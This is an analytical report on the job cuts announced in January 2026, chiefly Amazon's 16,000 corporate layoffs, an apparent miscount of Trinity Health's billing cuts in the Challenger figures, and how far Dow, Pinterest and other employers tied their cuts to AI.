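Amazon said it cut the jobs to remove layers of management and bureaucracy. That explains many of the management cuts, while years of heavy hiring better explain the cuts among other staff. AI probably contributed too, mainly because Amazon's leaders expected it to let them run the company with fewer people. Amazon did not claim in any of its statements about the cuts that AI was already doing the dismissed employees' work.

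### The message of 28 January 2026

Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, told staff on 28 January 2026 that the company was cutting "approximately 16,000 roles". In the message, which Amazon published the same day, she described the purpose as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Amazon uses "ownership" to mean giving employees the authority to make decisions about their own work. Galetti presented the cuts as the remainder of a reorganisation that many, but not all, teams had completed in October 2025, and she did not mention AI.

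Some employees knew about the cuts the day before the announcement because Amazon had accidentally sent out a calendar invitation that alluded to them and to "Project Dawn", an internal efficiency drive, according to *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* (Soper and Bishop, 2026).

The January cuts and about 14,000 corporate cuts in October totaled 30,000, the largest reduction in Amazon's history, ahead of the 27,000 jobs it cut in 2022 and 2023. Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees worldwide in early 2023, when it last gave a public figure. The two rounds equal 8.6% of that number, and the January round alone equals 4.6%. *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) puts the combined cut at almost 10%, which would be right if the corporate staff had since shrunk to a little over 300,000. The 30,000 jobs are less than 2% of Amazon's total workforce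 of 1.57 million, most of whom work in warehouses.

Amazon cut 16,000 jobs, but some of the people who held them may have stayed at the company. It gave most affected US employees 90 days to find another job internally, and told Washington State that anyone who did so in time would not be laid off. Departures in the state were due to begin on 28 April and run until late June, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

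### What Amazon's leaders had said about AI

In June 2025, seven months before the January cuts, chief executive Andy Jassy told staff in a message Amazon also published that he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. He wrote that the company would need fewer people in some current jobs and more in other types. He gave no number and said it was hard to know where this would end up.

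Amazon had already rebuilt its customer-service chatbot with generative AI, which produces text and images, and had more than 1,000 generative AI services in use or in development. Nearly half a million independent sellers were using its AI tools to create product pages and get advice. Jassy also wanted agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, in every business unit and in administrative departments.

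Galetti brought up AI herself when she announced the 14,000 cuts that October. In her message, published by Amazon, she expected staff to ask why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She answered that AI was "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and that Amazon had to be "organized more leanly" to keep up.

*Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (Dunn, Shalvey and Zahn, 2026) interpreted this as Amazon partly attributing the October cuts to AI. That is a fair reading, but Galetti described AI as a source of competitive pressure rather than a replacement for staff. She wrote that AI lets companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to move faster, and that fewer layers would help it do so. Her argument does not require a company to have automated any tasks.

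She also told staff that Amazon would look for more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains" in 2026. The January cuts were evidently part of this, so the October reasoning probably still applied, even though she did not mention AI in the second message.

The omission may have greatly affected the Challenger report, which probably lists Amazon's cuts under restructuring. If Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted them under AI instead, that category would have risen from 7,624 to 23,624 cuts, or from 7% to 22% of the January total.

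### Layers and over-hiring

Jassy played down AI's role when analysts asked about the October cuts, two days after Galetti announced them. He said the decision was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed it to culture. According to the trade magazine CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*, he said Amazon had grown so fast for several years that it ended up with many more people and layers. The extra layers, he said, slowed the company down by weakening the authority of the people doing the actual work, who should be making most of the easily reversed decisions themselves.

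He was speaking about the October cuts, but Galetti described the January cuts as part of the same reorganisation, so his explanation should largely cover both. However, he said "not right now at least", so AI could have mattered more three months later.

Amazon was trying to remove layers of management well before Jassy's June message. In 2024 he told each senior leader's organisation to raise its ratio of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025, according to Stocktwits' *Amazon Layoffs*. With the same number of contributors, that would require 13% fewer managers. Then, too, his reason was that fast growth had added managers and layers.

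Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, GeekWire reported, citing the technology publication The Information. If it reached about 350,000, Amazon had added some 230,000 corporate jobs in five years, and all the cuts from 2022 to January 2026 would reverse only about a quarter of that growth. According to Hallam, Amazon has said it hired too many people during the pandemic, when customers shopped more online. Andy Challenger also blamed over-hiring and surplus layers more than AI.

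However, over-hiring doesn't explain why Amazon made even larger cuts in late 2025. The pandemic boom was over by 2022, and the company had already made large cuts to correct for it. One possible reason for the timing is pressure from investors. Michigan Public (2025) reported that they wanted tighter finances and had been disappointed that July by Amazon's progress in AI compared with Microsoft's. Another possible reason is Jassy's expectation that AI would soon reduce the need for staff.

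Amazon's interests could have biased Jassy's answer in either direction. Amazon sells AI services to other companies, and an example of AI replacing thousands of its office workers would have been good advertising, which makes his denial more believable. But he also had staff to reassure. Soper and Bishop reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed an open letter criticising Amazon's AI strategy, and that these employees wanted a say in whether AI led to layoffs or hiring freezes.

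### Was AI already doing the work?

The WARN notice that Amazon filed in Washington State, which lists the job titles of 2,198 people, is the best public evidence on whether AI was already doing the work. Software developers were the largest group, and more than half of the cuts were in product and engineering teams, according to GeekWire. The rest included people in business intelligence, sales, marketing, design, quality assurance and human resources.

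AI may have replaced some of the developers on the list, since writing software is one of the tasks it does best. But Amazon's technical teams are large, so developers might top the list even if the company had cut every occupation by the same percentage. Checking this would require knowing what share of Amazon's corporate staff in the state are developers, and the notice covers only the people losing their jobs. It also includes no reasons for the cuts or descriptions of anyone's tasks.

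The job titles partly support Amazon's explanation. GeekWire noted that many of the posts cut from the software and product teams were graded "Manager III" or "Senior Manager", which suggests the company was removing layers of management. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* also reported cuts to directors of finance, software development, research science and design. Dozens of the cuts were to administrative and human resources assistants, some of whom may have worked for the departing managers.

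However, hundreds of the jobs cut were for software development engineers at levels I to III, who mainly write software. Removing a layer of management doesn't require dismissing the developers under it. Amazon must have had another reason for cutting those jobs, such as earlier over-hiring, cancelled projects or an expectation that AI would let smaller teams produce as much code.

The October list was more varied. Developers were again the largest group, but Amazon also cut jobs in legal, tax, advertising sales and video games, most of which barely appear on the January list. AI can help with legal and tax work, but shrinking a games division looks more like a decision about which businesses to invest in.

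Washington is a reasonable place to look for a pattern, though it accounts for only 14% of the January cuts. Amazon employs about 50,000 corporate staff in the Seattle region and cut 4,501 jobs in the state over the two rounds, equal to about 9% of that number. The worldwide share was 8.6%, so Amazon does not seem to have cut much more or less heavily at its headquarters than elsewhere. The mix of occupations cut may still differ outside Washington.

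Amazon has not named any tasks that AI took over from the employees it cut, or the tools involved. The tools Jassy described in June 2025 mostly served customers, sellers and warehouses, with no obvious connection to the work of the managers and developers who dominate the Washington list.

### Did the savings pay for AI?

On 5 February 2026, eight days after the cuts, Amazon said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on capital investment, citing AI, chips, robotics and satellites. It had spent about $131 billion in 2025, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q4 sales top Street; forecasts $200 billion in 2026 cap expenditures*. GeekWire reported that most of the planned spending was for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that rents out computing power, including for AI.

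Amazon doesn't say how much it saves by cutting a corporate job. If we assume each job costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and other expenses, the 16,000 January cuts save $4 billion a year and all 30,000 cuts save $7.5 billion, which is less than 4% of Amazon's $200 billion spending plan. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Jassy raised the plan to $220 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. The $20 billion increase is more than twice the assumed yearly saving from all 30,000 cuts.

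The savings would make more difference to profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years, while most salaries reduce profit straight away. A saving of $7.5 billion a year is about $1.9 billion a quarter, or 11% of the $17.4 billion operating profit that Amazon reported for the third quarter of 2025. Cutting staff could therefore help to keep profits up while the cost of the data centres is gradually deducted. However, the cuts also had an upfront cost. Amazon set aside $1.8 billion for severance in the autumn, or nearly $129,000 for each of the 14,000 October cuts.

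Jassy said the October cuts were not financially driven, which fits Amazon's profits better than its cash position. Profit for the quarter before the cuts was 38% higher than a year earlier, according to Dunn and colleagues. But that quarter included $9.5 billion in pretax gains on Amazon's stake in the AI company Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Those gains were larger than the total increase in profit of about $5.8 billion.

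Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investment, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025. In the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in, mainly because of its investment in AI.

Amazon thus had a reason to look for savings. Galetti's October message gives some support to the idea that it was moving money from staff to investment, since she wrote that the cuts involved "shifting resources to ensure we're investing in our biggest bets". Jassy had told analysts in May 2025 that a company with Amazon's view of AI would "invest very aggressively" in it, as Fortune (2025) reported. But the savings were so small compared with the cost of the data centres that Amazon would almost certainly have built them without the cuts. It is more plausible that heavy spending made managers stricter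 about other expenses than that Amazon cut jobs to pay for AI.

### Did managers expect to need fewer people?

AI may have led to the cuts through Jassy's expectation that it would shrink the workforce within a few years. A leader who believes this has less reason to keep a post that already looks unnecessary or to replace someone who leaves. This is the best supported of the ways AI could have led to the cuts, because Jassy stated the expectation in writing before either round. When Galetti told staff in October to expect further hiring and efficiency gains in 2026, she referred to his earlier remarks.

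The expectation did not necessarily cause the 16,000 cuts. Jassy's forecast had no schedule, and he declined to connect it with the October layoffs when analysts gave him the chance. Amazon could also have made the same cuts for the reasons he gave in 2024, when he was already trying to reduce the number of managers. AI may have affected the number or timing of the cuts without being the main reason for any particular one.

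Amazon's internal staffing plans would help settle the question, as they should show whether managers set lower headcounts because they expected AI to make teams more productive. Outsiders can't even check whether the corporate workforce has shrunk by 30,000, because Amazon said it would keep hiring in some areas and hasn't published a corporate headcount since early 2023.

### The closure of Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go

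On 27 January, the day before Galetti's message, Amazon announced that it would close all its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go stores. Fresh was a grocery chain, and Go was a chain of small shops where customers could take what they wanted and leave without stopping at a checkout. That evening Amazon began telling customers that it would discontinue Amazon One, its palm-recognition system, Soper and Bishop reported.

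GeekWire reported that the roughly 400 store jobs lost in Washington State were separate from the corporate layoffs. The headline figure of 16,000 therefore probably excludes store workers elsewhere too, which would mean Amazon cut more jobs than that in total that week.

The store workers lost their jobs because Amazon closed the stores, so management layers and AI don't explain these cuts well. The Go shops used cameras and sensors instead of cashiers, and their closure ended an attempt to automate shop work. Amazon stayed in the grocery business through its supermarket chain, Whole Foods, and was expanding same-day delivery of fresh food.

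### Amazon's later cuts in 2026

Galetti wrote in January that Amazon did not plan to "announce broad reductions every few months", but that every team would continue to review its organisation and make adjustments. Amazon has since confirmed at least five more rounds of cuts.

| Date | Main areas affected | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Corporate staff across the company | About 14,000 |
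| January 2026 | Corporate staff across the company | About 16,000 |
| March 2026 | Robotics | At least 100 |
| May 2026 | Support for independent sellers | "Relatively small number" |
| July 2026 | Development of large AI models | Not disclosed |
| October 2026 | Online stores | Fewer than 1,000 |
| December 2026 | Kindle, books, Amazon Business, human resources | Fewer than 1,000 |

In March, Amazon cut jobs in a division that designs robots, mainly for warehouses, according to Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*. In May it cut jobs in Selling Partner Services, which helps independent sellers join the marketplace and manage their accounts, as Outlook Business reported. In July it cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence organisation. Amazon said it was concentrating on the projects most valuable to customers, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon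 cuts an undisclosed number of roles in its artificial general intelligence* (2026). The March and July cuts affected people working on automation and AI, so they look like changes in what Amazon wanted to develop.

The October round extended to the United States, India and Britain, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The teams affected included customer service, seller support and retail engineering, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). In June 2025, Jassy had described working AI tools in areas that included customer service and seller support. If AI has replaced corporate staff at Amazon, it is more likely to have done so in these teams than in the management posts cut in January. The overlap is only suggestive, since the company did not link the cuts to those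 tools.

In December, Amazon cut jobs in its Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources units (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Brad Glasser, a spokesman, said the company had adjusted some teams so that they could "move fast as we innovate for customers" (KIRO 7, 2026, *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*). Galetti had given very similar reasons in January, and neither cited AI.

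Amazon has kept its assurance if "broad" means a company-wide reduction on the scale of January's. The October and December rounds together removed fewer than 2,000 jobs, compared with 16,000 in January. But Amazon has made new cuts every two or three months, and the last two rounds each affected several parts of the business, so an employee who took Galetti's message to mean that the layoffs were nearly over would have been wrong.

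Amazon planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 the year before, D'Innocenzio reported, so the office job cuts were not part of a general reduction in hiring. AWS sales grew by 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years. Because sales were growing, weak demand is an unlikely explanation for the later rounds of cuts.

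The total number of corporate jobs cut since January is unknown, and small cuts can easily escape notice. According to GeekWire, Amazon disclosed 84 extra cuts in Washington in late 2025 because a new state law requires employers to report all dismissals within 90 days of an earlier notice. Amazon called these cuts "individual business decisions". In November 2026 it filed a notice for another 95 in the state, with departures continuing into January 2027. A spokesperson said those 95 were part of cuts Amazon had already announced. Adding them to the later rounds could therefore count some jobs twice.

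## What lay behind the 17,107 health care cuts?

Health care employers announced 17,107 job cuts in January 2026, the most in any month since April 2020, when they announced 19,453 early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed January's cuts to inflation, high labour costs and lower payments from Medicaid and Medicare. Hospitals were under pressure, and several blamed their finances when they cut jobs. But the hospital cuts with published numbers add up to only a few hundred, and Challenger didn't name the employers behind the rest.

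Most of the 17,107 total may be an error. Trinity Health, a hospital group based in Michigan, cut 10.5% of the jobs in its billing department that month but did not say how many people that was. If the firm applied the 10.5% to Trinity's whole workforce, that figure would account for most of the health care cuts and most of Michigan's unusually high total. This is an inference from published figures, and neither the firm nor Trinity has confirmed it.

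### How Medicare and Medicaid payments affect hospital jobs

Medicare and Medicaid set most of their hospital rates in advance, so a hospital can't charge them more when wages or drug prices rise. Trinity Health, a Catholic non-profit with 92 hospitals, has little profit to absorb such increases. Its accounts for the nine months to March 2026 show that it spent 52 cents of every dollar of operating revenue on labour and 19 cents on supplies, and had 1 cent left as operating profit after all expenses (Trinity Health, 2026). Pay rates rose 3.5% from a year earlier, which would add about $290 million to the previous year's salaries, more than the total operating profit of $200 million.

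Government policy also affects how many patients have insurance. Trinity treats people regardless of their ability to pay, so when patients lose coverage, it may receive little for their care. In July 2025, President Trump signed a law that cut federal health care spending by more than $1 trillion, with especially large cuts to Medicaid. At the end of that year, an increase in subsidies for people who buy their own insurance expired. Trinity expected recent and future changes in government funding to lower its annual revenue by $1.5 billion, Healthcare Dive reported. That is about 6% of its revenue. To offset that loss through staffing alone, Trinity would have to cut its labour costs by about 11%.

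Much of this pressure had yet to arrive in January 2026. The law's main health provisions take effect only after the end of 2026, and Trinity's payment rates were rising when it cut the billing jobs. Trinity Health (2026) reported that its costs per case rose faster than its patient revenue per case in the last six months of 2025, by 2.3% compared with 1.8%. Its managers also expected government funding to shrink, but "lower payments" is a misleading description of Trinity's position at the time.

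Trade publications also reported that Trinity made an operating loss of $12.2 million in the year to June 2025, but that included $158.8 million in asset write-downs and $50.4 million in restructuring costs (Trinity Health, 2025). Without them, Trinity would have made an operating profit of $197 million, and it earned another $1.5 billion on its investments. It could probably have afforded to keep the billing staff for some time.

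Hospitals have other ways to save money. Andy Challenger mentioned cuts to pay and benefits, and Trinity has been selling hospitals that lose money. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported that Trinity sold one in Sioux City, Iowa, in September 2025 and plans to sell another in Springfield, Massachusetts.

Hospitals can cut billing jobs more easily than nursing jobs because an outside company can take over the paperwork. Trinity listed staff shortages among the problems that led it to cut billing jobs, but those shortages were of clinical staff, according to a statement quoted in The Gazette's *MercyOne hospital in Mason City laying off 34 employees* (2026).

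### The missing announcements

Becker's ASC Review's *7 hospital, health system layoffs in January* gives numbers or percentages for all seven employers on its list, but Trinity's percentage applies to a department of unknown size. Of the other six, Pomona Valley Hospital in California planned the largest cut, at 265 positions. Erie County Medical Center in Buffalo planned to lay off about 150 people, according to Fierce Healthcare (2026), and blamed low payments from public and private insurers. Hospitals in Minneapolis and northern New York each planned about 100 cuts, ECU Health in North Carolina planned 31, and Teton Valley Health Care in Idaho laid off 26 people. Together, the six announced roughly 670 cuts, or 4% of the industry's total.

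Lists like this leave out many small employers. The industry had 2,876 cuts in January 2025, so a few thousand in a month would be normal even without a major announcement. But trade reporters would be unlikely to miss a cut of 10,000 jobs or more. The January entries in Fierce Healthcare's 2026 tracker are far smaller than the 2,000 cuts announced in February at the insurer Cigna, or the 1,037 announced in September at a billing company owned by Tenet Healthcare.

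Michigan's total is just as hard to explain. Challenger, Gray & Christmas listed 19,714 cuts there. Michigan Public's *Michigan lost more jobs in January than every state but one* (2026) reported these as jobs the state had lost, but didn't say which employers had cut them. The Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, counted seven WARN notices in Michigan in the whole first quarter, covering just over 540 workers (*Michigan layoff notices show continued pressure in EV supply chain, higher education*, 2026). Even in the third quarter, the notices covered only 2,899 jobs (Upjohn Institute, *Interactive tracking for Michigan layoffs*).

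This gap exists partly because the firm can count a company's cuts in its headquarters state, wherever the jobs are. Michigan's total probably includes all of Dow's roughly 4,500 worldwide cuts and about 1,100 at General Motors. Only health care could plausibly account for most of the remaining 14,100 or so.

### How the firm may have miscounted Trinity's cuts

Trinity announced in mid-January that it would outsource part of its revenue cycle work. Revenue cycle staff assign billing codes to treatments, send bills and collect payments. The change would eliminate 10.5% of the department's positions, spread across 15 states, and a spokesperson could not confirm how many were in Michigan, according to WGVU's *Trinity Health to lay off over 10% of Revenue Cycle workforce* (2026). Trinity also declined to give a national number, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trinity Health cuts revenue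 cycle workforce by 10.5%*.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas lists cuts as numbers of jobs, so when an employer announces only a percentage, the firm presumably has to find a headcount and multiply. News reports about Trinity gave the 10.5% cut close to a total workforce figure of about 133,000, but didn't give the size of the billing department. Multiplying the two published figures gives 13,965 cuts, which the firm would then have listed under health care and in Michigan, where Trinity has its headquarters.

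| | Health care, nationwide | Michigan, all industries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published total, January 2026 | 17,107 | 19,714 |
| Dow and General Motors | – | About 5,600 |
| 10.5% of Trinity's 133,000 employees | 13,965 | 13,965 |
| Left for all other employers | 3,142 | About 150 |
| Published total, January 2025 | 2,876 | 2,923 |

A single mistake would thus explain both unusual totals. The remaining 3,142 health care cuts are close to the previous January's figure. They are also close to the industry's average of about 2,800 a month from February to November 2026, calculated from the totals Blumenfeld reported.

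The real number of billing cuts must be far lower than 13,965, since Trinity would reach that figure only if all 133,000 of its employees worked in billing. Even if one in ten did, the cut would be only about 1,400 jobs. Notices in Iowa covered 67 people in Des Moines and 34 in Mason City. Trinity's Iowa subsidiary, MercyOne, linked the Des Moines layoffs to the expected $1.5 billion revenue loss, according to Business Record's *MercyOne laying off 67 workers in Des Moines*. The Gazette also counted the loss of 40 jobs at a closing clinic as part of the billing changes, which would bring Iowa's total to 141.

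### How well the explanation holds up

The match in arithmetic is not proof, because a cut of about 11,000 to 14,000 jobs at another Michigan health employer would also fit the two totals reasonably well. The calculation also leaves only about 150 cuts for all other Michigan employers combined. That is low compared with nearly 3,000 the previous January, but plausible given that WARN notices covered only 540 workers in the whole quarter.

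Trying enough combinations of percentages and headcounts would eventually produce a match by chance. That is less of a concern here because there were few candidates. Trinity was the only Michigan employer on the list of January hospital layoffs, and the only one whose cut could not be worked out from published figures.

The firm's table of reasons is consistent with the error. If the firm put UPS's cuts under contract loss and Amazon's under restructuring, market and economic conditions is the only category large enough to include another 13,965 cuts. Trinity's complaints about low payments and rising costs would fit there. Outsourcing to another US company might describe the billing change better, but the firm listed no cuts in that category in January, so it either put Trinity's cuts under another reason or left them out.

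Challenger, Gray & Christmas has not published a list of the employers behind January's cuts that would settle the question, and it doesn't appear to have corrected the figure. Blumenfeld's web version of the January report still had no correction in May. The firm's *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) gives a health care total for the year of 19,228 at the end of February, and its *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) gives 23,520 a month later. If the firm had lowered January's figure to 3,142, February would have needed more than 16,000 health care cuts to reach 19,228.

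In the firm's November report, Blumenfeld described that month's 7,345 health care cuts as the most since January, so the firm was still using a high figure for January. This suggests that the firm stands by the number, or at least has not noticed a problem with it. The November report isn't independent evidence that the number was right, because each later report builds on the earlier ones.

Trinity's staffing figures are inconclusive. Its average workforce, measured in full-time equivalents, was 0.7% smaller in the nine months to March 2026 than a year earlier, far less than a 10.5% reduction. But the Iowa layoffs took effect only in mid-March, and if others did too, they would barely change that average. In September, Healthcare Dive still described January's cuts as 10.5% of billing positions and put the total workforce at 133,000, although that headcount may have been out of date.

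A miscount is more likely than a real cut of about 14,000 jobs that trade reporters missed. Reporters who follow hospitals might have overlooked a real cut at a health products manufacturer, but it would have to be very large. The firm that compiled the figures could also have made some other mistake, such as a typing error.

### What a miscount would change

If the firm did count 10.5% of Trinity's whole workforce, January's national total should be 94,470 plus the true number of billing cuts. January 2026 would then no longer be the highest January since 2009, because January 2023 had 102,943 cuts. Trinity would have to have cut almost 8,500 billing jobs for January 2026 to exceed that total. UPS and Amazon would still be the two largest sources of cuts, and AI's share of the total would rise only from 7% to 8%.

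The evidence that job cuts rose at other employers would be much weaker. The change would range from a 3% fall to a 35% rise before adding back Trinity's real billing cuts, rather than a rise of 25% to 74%.

The health care industry's published total of 45,082 cuts through November is 7% lower than in the same months of 2025, and would be about 36% lower without the suspected error. Hospitals' financial problems would be just as real, but they would have led to far fewer announced job cuts than the firm reported.

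### Whether AI played a part

Trinity did not mention AI when it explained the billing cuts. Its accounts list AI among its general plans for making operations more efficient, but they don't connect it with those cuts. Trinity said an outside partner would take over the work, so people at that company may now be doing it. The partner may also use AI, since billing involves a lot of routine reading and data entry. Advisers interviewed by HFMA (2026), an association for health care finance staff, expected hospitals to expand their use of AI aggressively in 2026. Some hospitals may move billing staff to other work in the department when software takes over their tasks.

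The firm can't have listed the 13,965 suspected cuts under AI either, because that category had only 7,624 in total.

In September 2026, Trinity gave notice of 557 further layoffs in information technology, which it was outsourcing too. The jobs included system administrators and engineers. The largest group was 49 people in the most junior grade of its service desk, News From The States reported. Trinity cited financial pressure. It also said health care technology was becoming too fast-moving and complex for one organisation to keep up with alone, and that a specialist partner would have more expertise. That technology could include AI, but Trinity did not say AI would replace the 557 employees.

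## Which employers tied their cuts to AI or automation?

Dow and Pinterest linked the job cuts they announced in January 2026 to AI, and Nike linked its cuts to automation in its warehouses. Autodesk said it was not trying to replace people with AI, and Citigroup's cuts were part of a plan it had made two years earlier. Dow's roughly 4,500 cuts probably make up 59% of the 7,624 that the Challenger report listed under AI, but the company declined to say how many were due to AI.

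### Which announcements could make up the 7,624

Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not list employers by reason, so identifying the employers behind the AI figure requires company announcements. Dow is the only employer whose cuts the firm linked to AI in its January report. Challenger wrote that Dow had "cited a shift to implementing artificial intelligence and automation".

The firm very likely filed Dow's cuts under AI, though that wording doesn't prove it. If it didn't, other employers must have announced all 7,624 of the cuts it filed under AI. Pinterest, Nike, Autodesk and Citigroup together announced at most about 3,555, less than half that number.

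| Employer | Announced cuts | AI cuts left to explain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dow | About 4,500 | 3,124 |
| Pinterest | Fewer than 780 | At least 2,344 |
| Nike | 775 | At least 1,569 |

Autodesk and Citigroup each cut about 1,000 jobs. Either company's cuts would fit within the remaining 1,569 in the category, but adding both would bring the five employers' total to about 8,055, which is too many. Both would fit if the firm had filed Nike's cuts under another reason. The totals therefore don't show which employers are in the category, though the companies' own explanations suggest that Autodesk and Citigroup are not.

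Without those two, at least 1,569 AI cuts are unaccounted for, or at least 2,344 if Nike's cuts aren't in the category. That is about a fifth to a third of the AI total. Amazon and UPS can't explain the gap, because each announced more cuts than the whole category contains.

The figure also depends heavily on how the firm classified Dow's cuts. If it had listed them under restructuring, AI's share of the January total would have been 3% instead of 7%.

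### Dow's plan to raise its earnings

On 29 January, Dow (2026) announced Transform to Outperform, a programme meant to add at least $2 billion to operating EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Dow expected $500 million of the gain in 2026, $1.2 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. About two-thirds would come from higher productivity and one-third from growth.

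This was an ambitious target given Dow's recent results. Its quarterly figures for 2025 add up to a net loss of about $2.4 billion and operating EBITDA of about $3.3 billion, which the plan would raise by about 60%. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 fell 9% from a year earlier, to $9.5 billion, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs in AI-driven restructuring plan* (2026).

Dow had about 34,600 employees and factories in 29 countries, and the 4,500 cuts came to 13% of its staff. It set aside $600 million to $800 million for severance, or $133,000 to $178,000 per job, and expected $500 million to $700 million in other one-time costs. It would spend most of the cash in 2026, before most of the benefits arrived.

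Jim Fitterling, then chief executive, said the plan would speed up Dow's response to a "prolonged trough" and to structural problems in the chemical industry. Dow had already been cutting jobs for a year. Eurofound's *Dow, Internal restructuring in World* (2026), a factsheet from the European Union agency that tracks large job cuts, records 1,500 layoffs under a savings plan from early 2025. Dow had also decided to close three European plants that make basic chemicals, affecting about 800 more jobs.

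Dow (2026) reported in its annual results that the savings plan had delivered more than $400 million of its $1 billion target by the end of 2025. Transform to Outperform was in addition to that plan. Dow had strong reasons to keep cutting staff even without AI.

Eurofound puts the new cuts at 3,700 to 4,500. The agency may have set the lower figure exactly 800 below the higher one in case Dow's total includes the European plant closures. If it does, about 800 of the cuts listed under AI resulted from closing plants. This is unlikely, because Dow reports the costs of the 2025 restructuring separately from those of Transform to Outperform in its accounts.

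### How much of Dow's plan depended on AI

Dow said it would reach its target of a $2 billion gain in earnings "in part by utilizing AI and automation". It was referring to the whole gain, a third of which would come from growth, and did not say that AI would take over the work of 4,500 people. AI could raise Dow's earnings without eliminating any jobs, for example by helping it set prices or use less energy in its plants.

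The job cuts would also provide only part of the productivity gain. Assuming each job costs Dow $150,000 a year, cutting 4,500 jobs would save $675 million, about half of the roughly $1.3 billion Dow expected from productivity. The rest would have to come from other savings, some of which may also involve AI.

A Dow spokesperson declined to tell Chemical Processing how many of the cuts were directly related to AI or how the company would use the technology. Sarah Young, Dow's head of media relations, instead described the purpose as "removing complexity, reducing bureaucracy and breaking down silos". Jeffrey Tate, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the programme would "radically simplify how we operate", Manufacturing Dive reported. Amazon gave much the same explanation for its cuts that week, and the Challenger report probably lists them under restructuring.

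Young also said that decisions about headcount "will be based on business need and the roles required going forward". So Dow announced a total number of cuts and a severance budget while still deciding at least some of the individual cuts. This suggests managers started from a savings target rather than from a list of jobs that software could already do. They may still have set the target higher because they expected AI to help.

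According to Eurofound, Dow wanted to automate processes, partly with AI, but the cuts also reflected stagnant growth in the chemical industry. Dow's own statements support the claim that it expected AI and automation to let it work with fewer people, but not that all 4,500 jobs were lost to AI.

### What Dow has disclosed since

By the end of June 2026, Dow (2026) had recorded $472 million in severance and related costs for the programme, nearly all of it in the second quarter. If the cost per job matches its January estimate, that covers about 2,700 to 3,500 of the 4,500 cuts. Fewer people may have left by then, because companies often record severance before employees leave. The headcount in the half-year results was still from the end of 2025, so it doesn't show how many had gone.

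The programme was ahead of schedule, and Dow raised the benefits it expected in 2026 from the $500 million targeted in January to roughly $700 million. Including its older savings measures, it expected more than $1.3 billion for the year. The July release doesn't mention AI or automation.

Dow's sales had meanwhile recovered, rising 20% in the second quarter to $12.1 billion, and it made a net profit of $802 million after losing $801 million a year earlier. The main reason was a shortage of chemicals caused by the conflict in the Middle East. Reuters' *Dow beats profit estimates on higher polyethylene prices, boosts savings target* (2026) explains that the near shutdown of the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted shipments and pushed up the price of plastics. Dow's prices rose 20%, while the volume it sold fell 1%.

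Dow's operating EBITDA was $1.6 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025. That increase was more than twice what the company now expected from its Transform to Outperform program in all of 2026, so the recovery does little to show whether AI was making Dow more productive.

Dow continued the cuts anyway, so weak sales in late 2025 can't be the only reason for them. But the recovery came from higher prices rather than stronger demand, so it had not solved the industry's underlying problems. Some of those price increases had already begun to reverse in the Americas in June. Dow (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $11.3 billion, up 13% from a year earlier but down about 7% from the second quarter.

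Some of Dow's cuts have been in Europe. In October, Eurofound updated its factsheet to record 116 job cuts at the company's petrochemical complex in Tarragona, Spain, down from the 138 first planned. The agency expects the programme to run until the end of 2027 and lists Germany and the United Kingdom as also affected. The AI figure in the Challenger report therefore probably includes jobs outside the United States.

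### Pinterest moved money and jobs towards AI

The social media company Pinterest announced on 27 January that it would cut "less than 15%" of its workforce and reduce its office space. It had 5,205 full-time employees in September 2025, so the cut is fewer than 780 jobs, according to Singh (2026), in *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI*. If Challenger, Gray & Christmas used the full 15%, as it used UPS's maximum of 30,000, it slightly overcounted Pinterest's cuts.

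Pinterest explained the cuts in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It intended to shift resources to "AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution" and to prioritize products that use AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut ‘Less Than 15%’ of Staff Amid AI Push*.

This differs from saying that AI now does the dismissed employees' work. The Challenger report would count every job Pinterest cuts even if the company hired as many people for the new roles, because Challenger doesn't subtract hiring from its total.

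Pinterest's wording could also mean that AI would replace some workers. Teams that "drive AI adoption" could be introducing tools for Pinterest's own staff, and those tools could reduce the number of people it needs. But the filing presents AI as something to invest in, and Pinterest had a commercial reason to invest. Singh reported that it was competing for advertising budgets with TikTok and with Meta's Facebook and Instagram.

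CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026) reported that Pinterest and Dow had both attributed layoffs partly to adopting AI. That is accurate, but the companies' reasons differed. Dow expected AI to make its operations more productive, while Pinterest mainly wanted to pay for more AI work.

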